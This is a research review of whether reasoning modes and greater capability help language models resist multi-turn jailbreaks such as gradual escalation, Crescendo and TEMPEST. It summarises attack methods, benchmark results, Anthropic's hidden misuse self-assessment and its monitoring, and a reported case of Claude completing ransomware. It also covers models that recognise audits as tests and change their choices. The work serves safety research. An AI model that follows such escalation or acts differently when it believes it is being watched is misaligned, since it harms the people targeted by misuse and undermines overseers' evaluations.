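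Tests of the separate steps give mixed results. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, compared several models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning generally improved their memory of the conversation but made almost no difference to whether they held back from an action, and a model needs both abilities to resist escalation. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), Gemini, Claude and GPT models classified prompts as attacks or ordinary requests, and all of them did better without reasoning. But the models had only a small reasoning budget, so longer reasoning might have helped.

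Reasoning may help a model withstand repeated challenges. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) challenged models' correct answers to factual questions over eight rounds. Eight of nine reasoning models were more consistent than GPT-4o. But the models differed from GPT-4o in many ways besides reasoning, and none of the questions was harmful. Proposing a specific wrong answer was among the most effective challenges against every model, and the models often made up a justification for switching to it.

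Reasoning can also have little effect because the model has largely settled on an answer before it starts. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a classifier on the internal activity of four open-weight models at the first word of their reasoning. The classifier predicted whether the model would refuse with 76% to 88% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers kept the first fifth of the reasoning and had the model finish its answer several times, the outcome rarely varied. The study used single prompts. In a long conversation, the right answer may be less obvious before the model starts reasoning, so reasoning could have more effect.

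### Grok 4.1 Fast

In Cisco's conversational test of 15 closed models, the reasoning setting had a large effect on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. Cisco tested the model with reasoning on and off, using the same prompts and procedure.

| Test | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Fall in points | Proportional fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn | 88.30% | 43.47% | 44.8 | 51% |
| Single-turn | 34.15% | 23.98% | 10.2 | 30% |

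Chance cannot explain either fall. Even if all the attacks within each conversation had the same outcome, the margin of error on the multi-turn fall would be about 12 points.

The proportional fall was larger in conversation, whereas a lower chance of success per try would have made it smaller there. With reasoning off, the two rates match the formula for about 5.1 independent tries. If reasoning had only lowered the chance of success per try from 34.15% to 23.98%, the same number of tries would still have succeeded about 76% of the time, but the measured rate was 43.47%. This calculation is rough, because the two halves of the test used different requests and real tries are not independent. But it suggests that reasoning did more in conversation than make each refusal more likely, such as helping the model use the history.

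Cisco's multi-turn rates do not separate gradual escalation from other strategies, but Conley and Chang report that Grok without reasoning was highly vulnerable to all five strategies they tested.

One model family is not enough to show whether reasoning helps in general. Grok without reasoning had the highest multi-turn rate of the 15 models in Cisco's test, so it had the most room to improve. A model that already refuses well might gain much less. Microsoft's catalogue page *Grok 4.1 Fast Non-Reasoning* also describes this version as less safe than the other models Microsoft had evaluated and offered in the same way, with a higher risk of jailbreaks. Even with reasoning on, Grok had the third-highest multi-turn rate in Cisco's test.

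Reasoning also may not be the only difference between the two modes. Conley and Chang treat them as the same model. The software developer Willison explains in *Grok 4 Fast* that the previous release used one set of weights for both modes, and xAI may have kept that design. But a single set of weights can still learn to behave differently in each mode. Microsoft's *Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning* lists input filters, training on examples of refusals, and reinforcement learning for following policy. If xAI concentrated that work on the reasoning mode, that mode would have better safety training as well as reasoning. Conley and Chang describe their design as comparative, not causal.

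### Kimi K2 and the TEMPEST attack

A test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 also found a large effect. The attack, TEMPEST, runs several conversations in parallel towards the same goal, drops those that make little progress, and switches between seven strategies, only one of which is gradual escalation.

*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young) tested the TEMPEST attack on ten models from eight developers in December 2025. The study's "1,000 harmful behaviors" are 100 behaviours from a public list, JailbreakBench, each tested on all ten models. DeepSeek V3.1 wrote the attacks and judged the replies, and an attack counted as a success only if it received the maximum harm score. The last column is calculated from Young's totals and includes messages from conversations that the search abandoned.

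| Model | Developer | Attack success rate | Messages to the model per behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Google | 100% | 3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral AI | 100% | 1 |
| GLM-4.6 | Zhipu AI | 99% | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek | 99% | 7 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 97% | 13 |
| Cogito 2.1 | Deep Cogito | 96% | 33 |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 78% | 80 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 73% | 80 |
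| MiniMax M2 | MiniMax | 55% | 43 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 42% | 28 |

The attack succeeded in 839 of the 1,000 tests. Six of the ten models were about as vulnerable as GPT-4, on which TEMPEST had a reported success rate of 97% with the same list. The larger models were not reliably safer, as the rank correlation between a model's size and the attack's success rate was only −0.12.

Kimi K2 Thinking's rate was 55 points lower than the standard Kimi K2's, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Young concludes that the comparison isolates the effect of reasoning, because the two models have the same architecture, size and training data.

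The standard and Thinking versions of Kimi K2, however, are separate models with different training. According to *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques*, Moonshot fine-tuned the Thinking version at a lower numerical precision than the standard one, and Microsoft's *Kimi K2 Thinking* places this step in the later stage of training. The two versions may also have been trained on different safety examples.

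The search also seems to have ended early for K2 Thinking. It normally stops when an attack succeeds, so the models that resist most should receive the most messages. K2 Thinking resisted 58 attacks but received only 2,804 messages in total, or at most about 48 per failed attack. gpt-oss-20b resisted only 22 attacks but received an average of 80 messages per behaviour. A longer search might have succeeded against K2 Thinking more often.

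Most of the attacks on the standard Kimi K2 also didn't need a long conversation. The conversations Young kept for analysis averaged 1.6 attacker messages, so many of the successes must have come on the first message. The 55-point difference therefore partly reflects how well each configuration resists disguised single requests.

DeepSeek V3.1 was both attacker and judge, which adds some doubt about the exact rates. In a sample of 500 conversations, its judgments matched those of a separate safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, 78.8% of the time. DeepSeek counted 74 replies as harmful that Llama Guard did not, and Llama Guard counted 32 that DeepSeek did not, so DeepSeek's rate was about eight percentage points higher. An error of that size could not explain the whole gap between the Kimi models unless DeepSeek judged their replies by very different standards.

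Young also lists Cogito 2.1 as a reasoning model, yet attacks on it succeeded 96% of the time. If its reasoning was on during the test, reasoning alone gave almost no protection against the same attack.

### Direct requests with a true switch

Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models provide a cleaner comparison, because the same weights can run with reasoning on or off. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) sent harmful requests to four sizes of Qwen3 in both modes. The table gives the share of final answers that a judge model labelled unsafe.

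| Qwen3 size (parameters) | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% |

Reasoning made all four models slightly less safe, though the difference for the largest is small enough that it could be due to chance. The figures also leave out harmful information in the reasoning itself, which users of open models can usually read even when the final answer is a refusal.

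In other tests of single requests, the effect was also small or inconsistent. Ri and colleagues generated 32 answers to each prompt with reasoning and 32 without. In 70% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and type of prompt, the majority outcome, compliance or refusal, was the same in both modes. Where reasoning changed the outcome, Qwen3 8B, Olmo 3 and Phi-4 tended to comply more with both harmless and harmful prompts, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b tended to refuse more of both. No model improved on both kinds of prompt, as it would have if reasoning had helped it tell them apart. However, Gao and colleagues found that reasoning made mid-sized models safer and larger ones more likely to give harmful help that someone could act on.

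These results do not contradict the Grok result, because none of the requests came at the end of an escalating conversation. They do show that not every model becomes safer with reasoning on.

The effect can also reverse when an attacker disguises the request. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports that reasoning tended to make models less safe on plain requests, but seemed to help gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.5-Air when they were tested with 56 jailbreak techniques. The two gpt-oss models belonged to the safest family in the study. One explanation is that reasoning helps a model recognize a disguised request as harmful, but only a model with good safety training then refuses it.

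### Training the reasoning to consider safety

In and colleagues tested gradual escalation directly, on reasoning models with different kinds of safety training. They used four smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the reasoning of its large R1 model. Their sizes ranged from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters. The researchers compared the original models with versions trained by three methods:

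- SafeChain uses R1's own reasoning, after a filter has removed unsafe examples.
- STAR-1 uses 1,000 selected examples in which the reasoning considers safety policies.
- R1-Alt, their own method, uses 1,000 examples with a fixed order. The model restates the problem, says in one sentence whether the request is harmful, and then either refuses or solves it.

The attack was the automated version of Crescendo. GPT-4o wrote the messages, and each conversation ran for up to eight turns. The goals were the ten tasks from the original Crescendo paper. A conversation counted as a success if any reply fulfilled the harmful goal.

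| Model size | Original R1 | SafeChain | STAR-1 | R1-Alt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 40% | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| 8B | 50% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 14B | 60% | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| 32B | 60% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Average | 52.5% | 32.5% | 22.5% | 15.0% |

All 16 models could reason, so reasoning alone was not enough to stop the attack. The original models, whose reasoning had no added safety training, were the most vulnerable at every size. For example, all four produced a white nationalist manifesto and instructions for a petrol bomb, while only one R1-Alt model produced each.

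Each cell covers only ten conversations, so a single one changes the rate by ten points. The 37.5-point difference between the averages for the original models and R1-Alt is well outside its margin of error of about 19 points, but the 7.5-point difference between the averages for STAR-1 and R1-Alt could easily be due to chance. STAR-1's protection was clearly weaker on the two larger models, where nine of 20 attacks succeeded, than on the two smaller ones, where none did. Ten tasks are too few to establish a trend with model size for the other methods.

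As with the method in *TRACE*, training on single requests gave some protection in conversation. It also didn't require more reasoning, since R1-Alt averaged 69 tokens (words or parts of words) per request, several times fewer than SafeChain. When In and colleagues left out the sentence assessing harm, the average rate of harmful replies to single-turn tests rose from 14.3% to 31.5% on the 7B model and from 4.8% to 15.6% on the 8B model. This is good evidence that the content of the reasoning matters more than its length.

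Part of the improvement is general caution. R1-Alt refused 11% to 32% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, while the original models refused less than 1%. A model this cautious will stop some escalating conversations without detecting where they are heading. Midway through one conversation about self-harm, R1-Alt refused a question that the other models answered. Although In and colleagues interpret this refusal as detecting the gradual change, the question was already suspicious enough that a cautious model might have refused it without the earlier turns. A version of R1-Alt trained on 3,000 examples refused only 2.4% of the harmless requests, with similar protection against single-turn attacks, but the published Crescendo results do not include it.

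### Reasoning or safety training

The evidence suggests that reasoning helps mainly when a model has learned to consider safety while reasoning. Reasoning made Qwen3 slightly less safe on direct requests, and the original R1 models, which also reason, complied in about half of the escalating conversations. Models did much better with short reasoning that included a judgement about harm. The large improvements in Grok and Kimi K2 fit this explanation if their developers gave the reasoning versions suitable safety training, but neither comparison can confirm it.

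The safety training may account for nearly all of the improvement, with the reasoning adding little. In and colleagues also tested a method called DirectRefusal, which replaces the reasoning about harmful requests with a stock statement that the model should not answer. With DirectRefusal, 8.9% of replies to single-turn tests were harmful, averaged over the four model sizes, compared with 7.3% for R1-Alt and about 82% for the original models. DirectRefusal was therefore almost as effective on single requests as teaching the models to assess harm. It led them to refuse about as many harmless requests as R1-Alt did, but damaged their mathematics and coding more.

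In and colleagues did not run Crescendo against DirectRefusal. That comparison matters because an explicit assessment should help most in conversation, where the evidence of harm is spread over several messages. They also did not test the models with reasoning switched off. Their results therefore show that safety training makes a reasoning model harder to lead into harmful answers, but not how much of that protection would remain if the same model answered directly.

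The gpt-oss results suggest that some of it would disappear, at least on single requests. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* tested gpt-oss-120b with an attack that tampers with the start of the model's reply. On one list of harmful requests, the attack never succeeded with reasoning on, but it succeeded 35.2% of the time with reasoning reduced to its fast mode. Turning reasoning down to save time or money may therefore also weaken the safeguards of a model with good safety training.

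## Whether more capable models recognize intent or comply more readily

Newer models know more than GPT-4 and are better at reasoning, keeping track of long conversations and following complicated instructions. Two hypotheses make opposite predictions about how these improvements affect vulnerability to gradual escalation.

According to the recognition hypothesis, a more capable model is better at working out what a user wants, so it should notice earlier where a conversation is heading. If so, attack success rates should fall as capability rises, and fall most in conversations, where the signs of harmful intent are spread over several messages. A more capable model should also refuse few harmless requests, because it can tell them apart from harmful ones.

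According to the compliance hypothesis, a more capable model is better at doing what the user wants, whatever that is. It correctly interprets hints, references to earlier messages, and requests that a weaker model would misinterpret, and it gives fuller answers. If so, attack success rates should rise with capability, especially for disguised or indirect requests.

The same model could both recognize intent better and comply more readily. In the homework example, a more capable assistant is more likely to notice that the outline and sample paragraphs add up to a graded essay. It is also more likely to understand a pupil who only hints at wanting the next paragraph, and the paragraph it writes will be better. Safety training may matter much more than either effect, in which case success rates would differ greatly between developers but hardly at all with capability.

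### A model's assessment of its own conversations

The best evidence for the recognition hypothesis comes from a technique that Anthropic has used since it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) explains that the system follows each reply with an exchange that users never see. The system adds a short instruction asking Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation, and Claude records whether the user made a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, whether Claude refused, and the reason for the assessment.

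Fable 5's self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

These percentages measure agreement with another model, so any slow escalations that the stronger classifier also misses do not lower the score. AI寒武纪's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作* (2026), a Chinese account of the work, lists a related limitation, which is that Claude learned the task from examples written by another model, Claude Mythos Preview, and so probably shares that model's blind spots.

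Anthropic also tested four sizes of model. At the same 1% false-positive rate, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest caught 96%. The 96% and Fable 5's 78% probably come from different sets of conversations. Anthropic built all four models, so differences in safety effort between companies cannot explain the increase from smallest to largest.

Another experiment suggests that larger models learned something more general than how to imitate their teacher. When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, detection of those harms hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed at 80% or higher.

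### Recognizing harm too late

A model can help with a harmful request and then recognize that the conversation was harmful. 新智元's *难怪Claude突然封号！Anthropic自曝* (2026) describes an example that Anthropic published. A user asked for a program to encrypt files, supposedly for a company's security exercise, and then asked for additions that turned it into ransomware. Claude provided the finished program. Immediately afterwards, it classified the conversation as a ransomware violation, gave it the highest priority for review and recorded that it had not refused.

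One published example is not enough to establish how often this happens, but judging a conversation afterwards is easier than refusing in time, for several reasons. The finished reply may be the clearest evidence of harm, and the model has not written it yet when it has to decide whether to refuse. The added instruction is also directly about safety, whereas during the conversation the model's main task is to help the user. And Anthropic trained self-assessment only on the text of the assessments, not on the replies before them, so this training gave Claude no practice in refusing earlier.

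Mistakes also do less harm when the only result is a flag. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations are harmful. A system with Fable 5's rates would correctly flag 78 of them and wrongly flag about 999 harmless ones, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct. Anthropic can tolerate this because it groups the flags by organization each day and looks for accounts with several serious ones. If a model instead refused every time it would have raised a flag, it would turn away about 13 harmless users for each harmful one.

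Attackers can also learn from a refusal. When Anthropic tested self-assessment as a live filter, it lowered the attack success rate only from 79% to 54%. According to AI寒武纪, a live block shows attackers which message gave them away, so they can reword it until it gets through. They learn nothing from a hidden flag. By using self-assessment for hidden flagging, Anthropic found a single customer with more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse.

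Other research has found a similar gap between recognition and refusal. In Husieva and Alvarez's study of small open models, the internal signal for harm was only weakly related to the signal for refusal. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* argues that frontier models lack "metacognitive coherence", roughly meaning that their actions do not always match their judgments of harm. It treats misuse detection as a capability that improves with more powerful models, and suggests that adding simple steps around a model could improve detection for some of them.

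The gap matters more when the model is an agent, because it may act before it refuses. In December 2026, the evaluation company Arena published a test of 15 open-weight models on 735 dangerous requests selected from 180,000 real conversations. Each model attempted each request five times in an isolated computer system. *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that the models complied in about 15% of runs on average, and that in 29.5% of cases the model refused only after taking an action. The action was not necessarily harmful, since an agent may open a file before it knows what the task involves.

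Agents that began by using a tool went on to comply 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those that began by writing a reply. Pausing to consider a request may help, but many of the written replies were probably refusals, which would produce the same pattern even if pausing had no effect. Arena's test also involved no follow-up messages from a user, so it provides little evidence about escalation.

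Self-assessment could help show whether a model in an escalating conversation fails to recognize harm or recognizes it and complies anyway. Each assessment already records whether a request was harmful and whether Claude refused it. A tester could collect the conversations in which a model complied and count how many it recognized as harmful. If larger models recognize most of their own failures, improving their understanding of users would help little, and developers would need to train them to act on what they recognize.

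### Understanding an encoded request

The compliance hypothesis predicts that weaker models are immune to some attacks because they do not understand them. A dataset from the GPT-4 era, Stanford AIMS Lab's *MHJ (Multi-turn Human Jailbreaks)*, allows a rough test. Scale AI released a different dataset with the same name in 2024. The Stanford dataset covers eight models and 23 harmful goals, disguised with two ciphers that replace some words with others. The requests came in single-turn and multi-turn versions. A refusal scored 0, partial compliance 1 and full compliance 2.

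| Developer | Least capable model | Middle model | Most capable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5: 0.21 | GPT-4: 0.91 | GPT-4o: 1.08 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku: 0.71 | Claude 3 Sonnet: 0.89 | Claude 3 Opus: 0.63 |
| Meta | Llama 3 8B: 0.47 | – | Llama 3 70B: 0.49 |

OpenAI's models fit the compliance hypothesis, because their scores rise with capability. The Claude and Llama models don't fit it, since Claude 3 Opus, the most capable Claude model, had the lowest score in its family, and the two Llama models scored about the same.

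If each model was given every goal once with each cipher in each version, the averages are based on 92 replies, and a difference of up to about 0.3 between two models could be due to chance. Within the three families, only GPT-3.5 clearly differs from the others.

GPT-3.5's low score does not necessarily mean that it had good judgement. The chance of a harmful reply to an encoded request is

P(harmful reply) = P(understands) × P(complies, given that it understands).

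The average scores in the table combine how often a model understands a request with how often it complies with the requests it understands. Suppose one model understands 20% of the requests and complies with all of those, while another understands all of them and complies with half. The first gives harmful replies 20% of the time and the second 50%, although only the second ever refuses a request it understands. The dataset has a separate label for whether the model understood the question, which makes it possible to estimate each factor on its own.

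As models improve, they lose the protection of not understanding some attacks, but safety training can replace it. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 are far more capable than GPT-4o, yet Franco's fixed disguises, including encodings, succeeded against them in fewer than 0.2% of attempts. However, *Into the Gray Zone* (Hung, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported success rates above 93% on seven frontier models, including GPT-5.2, for attacks set in apparently legitimate research contexts.

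### Which safety scores follow capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how scores on many safety benchmarks change with general capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score by combining its results on 12 tests, such as mathematics and general knowledge, using the weights that best captured the differences between the models. This single score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the results. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety test.

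A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, −1 means they are exactly reversed, and 0 means they are unrelated. Higher scores mean safer models on every safety measure, so a negative correlation means more capable models tended to be less safe.

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
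| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Tree search | Resists rewritten requests | −0.43 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists jailbreak templates found online | −0.31 |
| GCG | Resists computer-generated strings added to a request | −0.28 |

The more capable models were much better at recognizing moral considerations but no better at acting on them in these tests. Ren and colleagues suggest distinguishing tests of ethical knowledge from tests of propensity, meaning how a model tends to behave. An attacker's success depends on the model's behaviour rather than on the knowledge that the recognition hypothesis is about.

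The sycophancy result gives some support to the compliance hypothesis, because a model that defers to users' opinions may also be easier to lead through small steps. But the test measures agreement with a user's preferred answer and contains no harmful requests, so the connection is only plausible.

Capability had little or no clear relationship with resistance to the attacks in the three jailbreak tests. The correlations were all negative but weak. With 26 models, a correlation between about −0.39 and 0.39 could be due to chance, and only the tree-search result fell outside that range, by a small margin. The correlations with training compute were even closer to zero, from −0.09 to −0.23.

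All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have changed their safety training considerably since then. The jailbreak tests also replayed attacks that researchers had developed on other models, without adapting them in conversation. The results support the general point that a model can be good at recognizing harm without being good at resisting attacks more strongly than they support conclusions about how current models behave.

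Capability also affects how much damage a successful attack can do. On tests of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, the correlations were between −0.81 and −0.88, because the more capable models knew more of the dangerous material. Even if a newer model complies as often as an older one, each successful attack can do more harm on average.

### The weak correlation across frontier models

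The UK AI Security Institute had more recent data. In a December 2025 talk, Davies recalled that people had expected models to become hard to jailbreak once they were smart enough to understand the situation. The institute checked this using a competition run with Gray Swan, in which people attacked models in many situations. It compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions.

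The result was an R² of 0.097. R² measures how well a straight line through the data predicts one quantity from another:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors from the line) / (sum of squared differences from the average).

R² is 0 if the line predicts no better than guessing the average for every model, and 1 if it predicts every model's resistance perfectly. Here R² is 0.097, so differences in capability account for 9.7% of the variation in resistance.

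Davies describes the trend as positive, so more capable models tended to be slightly more resistant. The correlation is about 0.31 (the square root of the R² of 0.097). Knowing a model's GPQA score would therefore reduce the typical error in predicting its resistance by only about 5%, since √(1 − 0.097) is 0.95. The talk does not give the number of models, and with fewer than about 40, a correlation this small could be due to chance.

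Ren and colleagues' correlations for jailbreaks were about as weak but in the opposite direction. The direction may have changed because the developers of the most capable models had begun to invest more in safeguards by 2025, but chance or the difference in attacks could explain it equally well.

A weak correlation does not prove that capability has no effect, because developer effort is a confounder that affects resistance and may also be related to capability. Companies with large budgets can build more capable models and also spend more on safety training and filters, which would produce a positive correlation even if capability itself gave no protection. A company that builds a capable model but spends little on safeguards would weaken the correlation and could hide a real benefit of capability.

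The wide gaps between developers in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggest how much this effort can matter, and Davies credits the effort for UK AISI's experts needing more time.

Both hypotheses could also be true. If greater capability makes a model better at recognizing harmful intent and equally better at following an attacker's lead, the two effects will cancel out and the overall correlation will be near zero, even if both are strong. This is a serious possibility because recognition improved so much with model size in the self-assessment results. The correlation can only show that better recognition has not produced a comparable improvement in resistance.

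More capable models may also be better at recognizing tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares figures from Anthropic's automated behavioural audits. In 43% of the audit conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity suggested that it treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

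Such a model can seem better at recognizing harmful users when it has only become better at recognizing testers. However, these audits cover much more than jailbreaks, and cheema mainly criticizes Anthropic for saying little about how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. The size of any effect on tests of gradual escalation is therefore unknown.

### Artificial Analysis's comparison of refusal and intelligence

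A newer comparison covers more models but is less suited to the question. On 1 December 2026, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis launched a safety index for 56 models and plotted their refusal rates against its own measure of intelligence. The index combines five tests and rewards models for refusing harmful requests and for answering similar harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals (*Toward a safer future*, 2026).

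Because the combined score includes harmless requests, a model cannot score well by refusing everything. A model that recognizes intent should do well on both harmful and harmless requests, while one that is merely cautious should do well only on the harmful ones. The combined score is therefore a better test of the recognition hypothesis than the chart of refusal rates alone, which cannot distinguish the two kinds of model.

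The index does not separately measure how well models resist attacks that unfold over a conversation. Four of its five tests are public, and Artificial Analysis developed the fifth, which checks whether refusals hold "under common adversarial techniques". Such techniques can work in a single message. Even if some of the attacks take several turns, the combined score could rise without models getting any better at resisting them. Artificial Analysis plans to add more sophisticated attacks in later versions.

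The index is also less relevant to gradual escalation because it covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out subjects where the right response depends heavily on context. Many escalating conversations begin with requests that are acceptable in one context and harmful in another, as in the homework example.

Differences in filtering also complicate the comparison with intelligence. Artificial Analysis tested closed models through their developers' own services, where filters may block a request, but ran open-weight models itself without such filters. This reflects what an attacker would face. But because the most capable models are mostly closed, the filters could make refusal rates rise with intelligence even if the models themselves were no better at recognizing harm.

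### Larger and smaller models from the same developer

Comparing models of different sizes from one developer removes much of the confounding. In Kumarappan and Mujoo's scripted conversations about illegal activities, the larger GPT-5 and GPT-4o models complied more often than the smaller ones. Lack of skill probably does not explain the smaller models' lower rates, because even a hint of assistance counted as a success.

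The earlier conversation also had more influence on GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini than on GPT-5 Nano, as the compliance hypothesis predicts if larger models make more use of it. However, it affected GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini almost equally.

Cisco's adaptive attacks also succeeded more often against GPT-5.4 than against its smaller versions. But the three sizes of Claude 4.5 were about equally vulnerable in the same test, and so were the two sizes of Llama 2 tested against Crescendo.

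Size is only a rough measure of capability, and a developer may train its small models differently from its large ones. Still, OpenAI's results are a reason not to assume that a more capable model will resist escalation better. In these families, the largest model was never clearly more resistant in conversation than the smallest, even though Anthropic's self-assessment results suggest that larger models are much better at recognizing harm when asked.
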